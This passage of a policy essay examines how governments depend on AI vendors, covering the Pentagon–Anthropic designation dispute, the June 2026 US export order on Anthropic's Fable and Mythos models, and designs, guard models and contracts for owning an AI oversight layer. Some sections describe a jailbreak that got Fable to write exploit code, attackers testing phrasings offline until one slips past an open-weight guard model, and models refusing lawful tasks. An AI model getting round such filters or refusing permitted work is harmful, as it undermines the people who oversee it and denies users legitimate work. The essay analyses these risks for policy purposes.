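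The majority's reading could matter a great deal to companies that sell oversight, because guardrails exist to stop some uses of a system. Taken literally, the definition might cover a vendor that refuses to loosen a filter, since the filter shapes how the AI operates and denies the buyer a function. The court did not consider such a product, and the argument would be much weaker if the department itself had ordered the filter. But a vendor that wanted to refuse to change a threshold would have to take the possibility seriously.

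On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court does not appear to have acted on the petition by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

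In the meantime, the designation stands. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some contractors may stop using them even for non-military work, which would bring back part of the wider ban that Judge Lin struck down.

### What OpenAI, Google and the others accepted

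OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says its deal also has red lines, including one against mass domestic surveillance. The two companies differ more in how they would enforce their limits than in the limits themselves.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov, before the designation | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that the department or its contractors control | Only in the cloud |
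| Who runs the filters | Nobody at Anthropic; the monitor only records scores | OpenAI, with full discretion |
| Can the vendor's filters block a request? | No | Yes |
| Can the vendor change the safeguards after delivery? | Only by supplying a new model | Yes, by updating the filters |

The Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which could do little except object, and signed with OpenAI, which can block requests as they arrive. Michael's original fear that a company might interfere during an operation applies more to OpenAI's arrangement than it did to Anthropic's.

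The contract wording may explain the choice. If OpenAI agreed to lawful use in general, the department could demand a correction whenever a filter blocked a lawful task. Anthropic's contract would have supported the vendor in such a dispute. The public can't check this because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract documents.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's filters don't restrict the military much. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei described the agreed "safety layer" as mostly "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company lost, so the remark is weak evidence. A disputed Pentagon document that called for "minimal refusal rates" at least suggests that someone in the department expected refusals to be a problem.

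Even less is public about the other suppliers, including Google and xAI. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". The War Department announced its eight approved suppliers for classified networks in May, four months after Hegseth's directive, so their contracts presumably include "any lawful use". Outsiders can't confirm that or find out who controls each company's filters.

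The clause also has a practical limit, because it settles what the department may ask a model to do while the developer's training still influences whether the model complies. A system supplied for any lawful use can decline a lawful request, as the CDC found. The department would then have grounds to complain but would still need the developer to retrain the model.

### Who should set the limits?

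Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. If each vendor wrote its own rules of war, military policy would depend on which company had won the contract. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this view and left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks of constrained and unconstrained AI. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

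Elected control of the military doesn't oblige a company to supply its products for every military use, though. A vendor may also know things that its customer doesn't. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and did not judge the department's skill at running operations. A vendor can set limits on this basis without trying to run those operations, just as a transformer manufacturer can refuse to approve a 10% overload without trying to run the grid.

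That comparison helps Anthropic more on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. The claim that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose targets is technical, and the department could test it. Refusing to help with mass surveillance of Americans is mostly a moral and political judgment. A company can still make such a judgment about its own work, as individual engineers do. But when the company is hard to replace, its refusal works like a rule for the whole state. If five other suppliers could do the job equally well, the same refusal would have little effect on the government. Less dependence would make it easier to respect both a vendor's conscience and a government's authority.

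The dispute was over whether the government could go beyond the ordinary ways of dropping a vendor. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, lists options such as ending contracts, declining renewals and telling prime contractors not to use Anthropic on particular projects. Hardly anyone argued that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The best reason for going further is that Claude was also inside contractors' products, and cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from them. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the secretary could reasonably choose "a clean break" over an inquiry into each contractor's use. Judge Lin, ruling a month earlier, was less persuaded. She noted that procurement rules already seem to have tools for dealing with risky subcontractors, and that Michael hadn't raised the problem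 in his memo.

Private terms are a poor substitute for law, even when the terms themselves are good. Anthropic had already loosened its restrictions for national security customers, and it negotiated the rest in private emails. It could drop the two remaining prohibitions at any time without asking anyone. Executive discretion has the same weakness, since a later secretary could replace Hegseth's directive with another memo.

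Suppose an agency buys location records for a million Americans and wants a model to list everyone who went to a protest. If no statute forbids this, a contract that permits "any lawful use" allows it. Anthropic's terms would probably have forbidden it, and OpenAI's might, depending on how OpenAI defines mass surveillance. A statute against it would apply to any model the agency used, including one it ran itself. Amodei's argument that surveillance law had not kept up with AI was in effect a case for Congress to act.

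Legislation can also go wrong. Congress put the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law before anyone sold a model like Claude, and three judges could not agree on whether the word covers how a developer trains such a model.

### Capability and constraints

The department depended on Anthropic in two ways. Some of its work would stop or get worse without Claude, and it could not use Claude for purposes that the contract prohibited or that the model's training might lead it to refuse. Moving Maven and most of the classified systems to other models reduced the first dependence. The effect on the second is less clear, because the department exchanged one developer's constraints for those of several others and did not write any of them itself.

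The grid company would quickly notice the loss of a capability, but it could miss a constraint for years. If the vendor withdraws the agent, the alarm summaries stop, and the company loses $2,000 an hour. If the developer trained the model never to propose an overload above 5%, the company won't find out until a hot afternoon when it needs to overload a transformer by 10%.

A buyer can test separately for dependence on the model and for refusals of lawful work. To test for dependence, it could run for a day without the model and record what its staff can't do. To test for refusals, it could give the model a few hundred lawful tasks that it might need done in an emergency and count how many it refuses. The Pentagon could have run the second test on Claude Gov at any time. A high count would have supported its case much better than a memo about trust, while a low count might have shown that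 the dispute was mostly about the contract.

People can also rely on a constraint without knowing it. If the grid company's model has always refused to switch off a protective relay, the engineers may never have added that rule to their own gateway, and they would lose the safeguard when they changed models. When the Pentagon removed Claude, a contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans ended too. The government has not released most of the terms of the new contracts, so it is unclear whether they contain an equally strong ban.

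## What if the vendor answers to a foreign government?

The Pentagon could put pressure on Anthropic because both are subject to American law. A defence ministry in Paris or Canberra that buys its oversight layer from an American company has a contract, but no say over the government whose orders the company must obey. That government could force the company to stop serving the ministry even if the company wanted to continue.

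### Watching, cutting off and altering

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes the general problem. Global networks tend to rely on a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records by subpoena to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, after American pressure and an EU order, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

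Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, apply the idea to advanced AI, where the hubs are a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. An oversight layer in a vendor's cloud is an even clearer example of a hub than a model is. If the grid company were in Portugal and its filter ran in Virginia, the American government could also obtain the notes and logs that an intruder at the vendor could read.

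Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can make an American provider hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal affairs director, whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

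If the filter fails closed, cutting it off would also stop the AI. The vendor's home government could also make the vendor change what the filter lets through, a third power that mattered less with bank messages. No public case shows a government secretly doing this to an ally's AI filter, but the events of June 2026 included a mild, open version.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

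Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of the company's models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

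Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, call the order to Anthropic the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that, until then, the United States had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of a US software service as an export, so a careful lawyer advising a European ministry in May could reasonably have rated the risk as low. Buying access through another company's cloud didn't help, because the order bound Anthropic and so covered every platform that offered its models.

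Outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. InfoQ (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible".

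The letter is not public, so an allied government had no published test it could try to meet to regain access. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of approved US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

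### What allied governments lost

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access within days. Cyber defenders in other partner countries lost access too, and the first organisations to get it back were all American. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by September 10, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That was about ten weeks after the US controls ended, so the controls explain only part of the delay. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government on which international partners to add.

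The practical loss from Fable was probably small. The model was three days old, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost the model, but few of them could have come to depend on it in three days. No public account appears to describe a government service that failed. Losing a filter that a ministry had tuned for three years would be much worse, because the ministry would have to shut down its AI or run it without oversight until a replacement was ready.

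Politicians reacted mostly to the demonstration that Washington could block AI models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of their responses. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

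The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France the following week. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) found in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding came of it.

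### What Anthropic promised in return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the terms in a letter seen by Reuters and reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to inform the government of "any malicious activity". In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised designated US agencies early access to certain new models and their safeguards.

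The company also worked closely with the government to train a new filter. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The change may well have been sensible, but it meant that a programmer at a Danish ministry would have met more refusals in July because of talks between an American company and the American government, in which Denmark had no part.

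Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity affects surveillance, as does its practice of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Both measures have a clear safety purpose, and nobody has shown that the United States used them to spy on an ally. But an allied army that tests its own networks for weaknesses can look much like an attacker. Anthropic hasn't said in its published commitments whether it would report such work to Washington, or whether it would tell the ally.

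Early access to safeguards also lets American testers learn a filter's weak points before most foreign customers have used it. Britain had some of the same knowledge because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. A smaller ally without such an institute would have had to rely on what others told it.

### Kaspersky and a monitor that inspection could not clear

The US government has itself worried about a foreign vendor. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. The department cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could force the company to help. Congress soon extended the ban to the whole federal government. Like CrowdStrike's Falcon, antivirus software does a job similar to an AI monitor's, and it can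 also send suspicious files to its maker.

The US government published no proof that Kaspersky had misused its position. In October 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the company's software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency worker. Kaspersky denied helping anyone. It said the program had recognised the agency's hacking tools as malware and uploaded them for analysis, and that the company deleted the files once it understood what they were. Even if that is true, the software sent American secrets to a Russian company while working as designed.

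Kaspersky tried to win back trust by moving the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and opening centres where governments could examine its source code. Even so, in June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned it from selling to Americans and from supplying updates after September 29. Kaspersky replied that the department had based its decision on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns, without fully evaluating its products. But the department's main concern was that Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction, which inspecting its code could not change.

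Before the deadline, Kaspersky used its update channel to replace its software on many Americans' computers with UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Some customers said the new program appeared without warning. Kaspersky said it had told customers about the move and wanted to avoid a gap in their protection. A vendor that could replace one monitoring program with another could presumably have installed harmful software instead.

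The American legal argument against Kaspersky, that its home government could compel it to cooperate, also applies to American vendors. A European government that buys from them is relying on the alliance, on American courts and on past behaviour.

### Limits that the company itself imposed

Vendors make some of these decisions themselves. Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, since 2022. That September, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said Starlink had not been active there and that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be used as a weapon.

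Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact with each other. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine kept using Starlink because no other service could do the same job at that scale.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the reporting in its own business records, without reading the customer's data. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that its cybersecurity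 services for Israel would continue.

According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. Microsoft's refusal thus seems to have done Israel little harm, whereas a refusal by SpaceX could decide whether a Ukrainian operation went ahead. The two companies had similar freedom to act, but only Israel had an alternative to its vendor.

### A prosecutor's email and a Swiss army assessment

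Sanctions can cut off a single person inside an organisation from a vendor's services. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", without saying who made the decision.

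*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, describes a later case. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, was also sanctioned by the United States in 2025 and no longer has access to American digital services. The court has since said it will replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

A targeted sanction could do more damage to an oversight layer than the loss of one mailbox. If a ministry's only two filter administrators log in through the vendor, sanctions on both would leave the filter running with nobody at the ministry able to change it.

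The Swiss army considered such risks before deciding whether to buy Palantir's software. In December 2025 the magazine Republik reported on an internal army assessment from a year earlier. The army's experts had concluded that they could not technically rule out American access to Swiss data, and that the army might need Palantir's own specialists to run the system in a crisis. They recommended looking at alternatives. Palantir disputed the reporting, said that customers control their own data, and went to court in Zurich to seek a right of reply. Switzerland is neutral, which probably makes it less willing than a NATO member to accept the risk. Its army could also refuse without having to replace an existing Palantir system.

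### Which kinds of sovereignty smaller countries can afford

Countries outside the United States and China have little prospect of training their own leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey estimate that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The 100,000-chip clusters that developers now use cost $3–5 billion and draw 130–180 megawatts, compared with about five for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Spending more doesn't remove the dependence on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, yet it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

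A model that trails the leaders by a year or two is more affordable, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest four things that a smaller state can buy. The last column of the table applies them to an oversight layer.

| Form of sovereignty | Their rough cost | What it would add to control of an oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A filter or monitor that keeps working when a foreign service stops |
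| Control of data and the legal power to audit | Modest, mostly legal work | Logs that stay in the country, and a right to test the vendor |
| National models, adapted from open-weight ones | Under $10 million per model | Filters that understand local languages |
| Testing capacity and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | People who can tell whether a filter has become worse |

The full proposal calls on governments to negotiate guarantees of continued access, share machines with their neighbours, and use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback. It also calls for them to store the fallback's parameters at home and regularly practise switching to it. A repeat of June 2026 would then degrade a country's AI instead of stopping it.

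The advice to use suppliers from two countries is hard for American allies' defence ministries to follow. In practice it means one American supplier and one Chinese supplier, and most of these ministries would refuse the Chinese one. France's Mistral is another option, but its models are less capable. Many allies would therefore have to rely on the open-weight fallback.

That fallback may well be Chinese too. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests by British and American government institutes in July 2026. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Those tests measured skill at attacking networks, and a model that lags there could still be good at spotting a planted instruction. But Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a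 ministry would have to supply the guardrails itself. If those guardrails ran in the American vendor's cloud, the same cut-off would disable them. Moonshot also recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, which is affordable for a ministry but perhaps not for a small power company.

Guarantees of access look like the weakest part of the plan. The EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves draw a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because such assurances are never fully credible. The long-term costs differ, however, since a navigation satellite works for many years while a leading AI model can be out of date within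 months.

They acknowledge that they generalise from one episode and that their cost figures are uncertain. The June order may be an aberration. They reply that governments tend to reuse an instrument after showing that it works.

### Europe's laws and China's draft controls

The European Commission had proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the order. One of its two main laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimates total investment across chips, cloud, AI and open-source software at €422 billion over a decade, but hasn't settled who will pay. Parliament and the member states have to approve both laws.

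For oversight, the purchasing rules matter more than the data centres. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would require a strong European sovereignty standard under the proposal, and the other 90% would stay open to every supplier. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. A monitor for a national power grid would be an obvious fit for the 10%, but officials might class it as ordinary security software.

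The French council warns that using data centres in France would not prevent a cut-off of American services, though it may help in negotiations with Washington. The council wants public buyers to prefer European products so that European suppliers have customers.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future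 of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The American order stopped people from using a model that ran in the vendor's cloud. The Chinese draft would not affect cloud users, but it could stop a company from installing a restricted model on a foreign ministry's own machines. In either case, a ministry that had already downloaded a public model would keep it, although it might not get the next version on the same terms.

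Washington could also restrict the fallback. Reports in July that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models drew protests from Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and many smaller companies. American policy could then affect both an ally's main system and its fallback. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the model files at home instead of relying on a download site.

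### Why an ally might keep the foreign vendor

Allies already accept this kind of dependence, for instance on the software that keeps their F-35 fighters flying. Shared products let them exchange data and warnings quickly. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the G7 that Europe and the United States use each other's trusted technology and have linked financial systems. The dependence is also mutual. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and chipmakers everywhere need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Commercial pressure may partly explain why the June controls lasted less than three weeks.

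CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order also hurt the United States by pushing European and Asian customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can suddenly switch off. If American officials agree, they will be slower to issue another such order.

A domestic system can also miss more attacks. Suppose a small state faces 100 serious attacks a year on its government AI, and each one that succeeds costs $1 million. An American oversight layer misses five and a domestic one misses 15. Both layers cost $6 million a year to run. If a foreign order stopped the American layer for 19 days and the state had no spare, the government's AI would stop too, costing $5 million a day, or $95 million in total.

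| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost if the chance of a cut-off is 5% | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| American layer only | $15.8 million | $30 million |
| Domestic layer only | $21 million | $21 million |
| American layer, with the domestic one on standby | $17 million | $17.1 million |

If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 5%, the state's cheapest option is to buy only the American layer and accept the risk. Adding the standby becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds about 6.4%, or about 3.2% if the cut-off would last twice as long. Relying on the domestic layer alone is never cheapest, because its extra misses cost more than a second subscription. These results support Woodward and Rogoyski's preference for a fallback over full independence, but only for a state that thinks a cut-off is likely enough to pass the threshold.

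Only one such order is on record, so nobody can estimate that chance well. It surely differs between Britain and a country in a trade war with Washington. A cut-off is probably most likely in a political crisis, when a country would need its AI most. The figures also leave out spying and secret changes to the filter. A standby protects against neither, because the foreign layer would keep running and nobody would have a reason to switch.

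## Which designs, contracts and laws reduce the dependence?

A standby oversight layer helps only if the government can switch to it without the vendor's cooperation. This is hard when the vendor owns the gateway, the logs and the passwords. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a division of ownership that would let the state switch on its own. Companies could supply the AI models, but the state would own the software that determines how it uses them.

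### Six things for the state to control

Wei and Shu define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six elements of an AI-supported decision. The table's last column applies them to the grid company.

| Element | What the state controls | At the grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which AI outputs may inform which actions | An alarm summary may support a relay change, but not the shutdown of a substation |
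| Routing | Which model or reviewer gets each task, and what takes over after a failure | Summaries go to a second model when the first is down |
| Version | When to install, keep or reverse an update | The filter stays on its tested version until the company approves a new one |
| Constraint | What the system refuses, and when it must ask a person | The 5% limit on overload changes |
| Audit | The logs and the power to review them | Scores, proposals and approvals stay on the company's machines |
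| Action | Who gives final approval | The supervisor |

In one design, incoming data gets a label recording its source and reliability. One or more models analyse the data and return structured results, such as a list of options, but never commands. State-owned software chooses the model for each task, checks the result against the state's rules and sends doubtful or dangerous cases to a person. An authorised official must approve any consequential action before it happens. The system logs the model, its version, the rules that applied and the decision, so staff can investigate a mistake or return to an earlier version.

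Every model's answer has to reach the gateway software in the same format. If one vendor's model rates a risk as 0.98 and another's rates it "severe", a translation step converts both to the state's own scale, so the gateway needs no new rules when the vendor changes. Wei and Shu suggest that allies agree on such formats and on common rules for logs and approvals, instead of all buying the same model.

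They consider a "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard by itself. The grid supervisor may approve every setting but choose only from the options that a vendor's training and filters have left available. Their test for any military system is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

Nobody has tested the design. The paper outlines a proprietary framework, the Energetic Paradigm, but omits its internal methods because they are trade secrets, so outsiders can't build it or measure how well it works.

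State-owned rules can block what a model would do, but they can't make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. The government therefore gets only the tasks that its rules allow and the model will carry out. It can allow more tasks with a memo, but it needs a retrained model or a different one for tasks the current model refuses.

With two models, the government gets (M₁ ∪ M₂) ∩ G. If each model refuses 3% of lawful tasks and their refusals are independent, both refuse 0.09% of those tasks, or about one in 1,100. If half of the tasks that one refuses are also refused by the other, both refuse 1.5%, or about one in 67.

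The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much this limit can matter. The department already had much of the control that Wei and Shu recommend, because Anthropic could not alter Claude Gov after delivery. The department and Anthropic still disagreed about what the contract prohibited and what a future version might refuse to do.

### When the government owned the monitor itself

US civilian agencies have tried parts of this approach in cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security has run an intrusion detector, EINSTEIN, since the early 2000s. Its sensors monitor traffic where agencies' networks meet the internet and compare it with signatures, which are patterns from attacks analysts have already seen. Contractors built the system, but the government chooses the signatures and keeps the alerts.

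EINSTEIN missed the SolarWinds intrusion. The Russian intruders used new internet addresses and disguised their traffic as the Orion software's own, so no signature matched. GAO had found in 2016 that EINSTEIN's signatures covered only 29 of 489 known vulnerabilities in five common applications.

The rule that detected the theft of State Department email in 2023 also belonged to the government, but it looked for unusual behaviour instead of known attacks. Owning EINSTEIN allowed the government to improve it but didn't provide the method or skill to do so. Ownership did help after FireEye described the SolarWinds attack, because officials could then search EINSTEIN's records for the same signs.

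The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which began in 2012, is closer to Wei and Shu's design. Civilian agencies install sensors from many vendors to count devices, find missing patches and check who has access to what. The results go to a dashboard at each agency, which passes a summary to a federal dashboard. Around 2020 the programme moved its dashboards from RSA's Archer to software from Elastic. Because the sensors were separate products, the programme could change its dashboards without starting over.

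The common format was harder to get right. GAO examined three agencies in 2020 and found that none had effectively met all the programme's key requirements. Contractors had not always given devices unique identifiers, so the tools could not count the hardware accurately. An AI oversight layer could miscount incidents in the same way if two monitors reported one incident under different names. The state can trust a dashboard it owns only if someone keeps checking the translated data.

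In a series of exercises called the Global Information Dominance Experiments, the Pentagon's AI office combined data from different companies' systems through a layer that didn't depend on any of them. Bright and colleagues take this as proof that vendor independence works in practice. The exercises support the routing part of the design, but combining data is easier than enforcing rules on an AI agent that someone is trying to deceive.

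The state may now be able to build its share of the software cheaply. Green (2026), in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, describes an Army pilot in which he used AI agents to turn about 60,000 pages of procurement law and policy into a database that other agents can search. It took two weekends, less than 20 hours of his attention and about $1,700 in model fees. Building it conventionally would have cost $840,000 to $1.2 million, according to a standard government cost model. A colleague who had not worked on the project then took it over with his own agents.

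Unlike Green's database, a gateway has to withstand attackers, so testing and accreditation would add to the cost. But even if they cost a hundred times as much as his model fees, the total would be $170,000, a small fraction of the ministry's $60 million switching cost. Under Green's proposal, the state would own the rules, but the Pentagon would still rent its models and agent tools from companies and so depend on them.

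### Guard models that a buyer can run itself

A guard model is an AI model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. By late 2025, Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI had all published open-weight guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks text and images against a set list of hazards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy written by the buyer and classifies each text against it. A grid company could give it rules about relays and change those rules the same day without retraining the model.

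Llama Guard 4 needs only modest hardware. Its 12 billion parameters take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one data-centre chip with memory to spare. If the chip checked ten maintenance notes a second, it would get through the grid company's monthly 10,000 notes in about 17 minutes. The company would want a second chip in case the first failed.

Staff cost more, because someone has to set the thresholds, plant test attacks, and follow news of jailbreaks that a commercial vendor might have seen first at another customer. Keeping one qualified person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five employees once holidays and illness are included. A small power company might share such a team with its neighbours, but a mistake by the team would then affect all of them.

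Attackers can download the same open-weight guard model the buyer uses and try thousands of phrasings on their own machines until one gets through. The buyer will see nothing in its logs until the real attack. Tuning the buyer's copy on private incidents makes this testing less reliable but doesn't rule it out. An open-weight guard may therefore serve better as a standby or a second check than as the only filter.

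The licence for a downloadable model may contain the kind of restrictions the buyer hoped to escape. Meta's standard terms for its Llama models forbid military uses, and the company had to make exceptions for the US government and its allies. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a permissive open-source licence without such a ban. Once a buyer has a copy of either company's model, the company cannot switch it off remotely.

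### Contract terms that make leaving possible

A pinning clause has to cover detection rules, because one that left them out would not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update. It also has to set an end date, because vendors retire old versions. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives an example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to test models, to shut down on the same day. A team that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests in the same weeks that it needed them to choose a replacement model.

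Zava therefore wants a period in which the buyer can run the old and new versions side by side. Thirty days is ample for automated tests, because the grid company could send 2,000 planted attacks through both filters in a day and compare every verdict. But thirty days may be too short for a security accreditation or for analysts to learn which of the new alerts to trust.

Export rights determine what the buyer can take with it when it changes vendors. Bright and colleagues recommend that contracts name the export formats and require the vendor to help with the move. They also propose giving the government unlimited rights to any model a vendor trains on government data, including its parameters. A guard vendor would probably resist, because a filter tuned on a ministry's incidents still contains the vendor's own product. Bright and colleagues accept that what a vendor brings to a contract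 can stay proprietary as long as its interfaces don't lock the buyer in. The ministry could settle for its thresholds, block lists, logs and labelled incidents, which would be enough to start tuning a rival's product.

The buyer should take copies every week rather than at the end of the contract. A clause promising 90 days' notice of withdrawal would not have helped against the American order of June 12, 2026, because a contract can't override an export control. It does protect the buyer if the vendor wants to raise its price or leave a market.

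Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds the vendor's source code and model parameters and releases them to the buyer after an agreed event, such as bankruptcy. A ministry can't be sure that the deposited code matches the product in use unless it regularly builds the product from the deposit and runs it. Britain had the same problem with the Huawei code it inspected. A ministry that buys abroad also needs a holder outside the vendor's home country, or an export order might block the release too. The deposit is useful only if the ministry has engineers who can run it.

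### An exit drill for one agency

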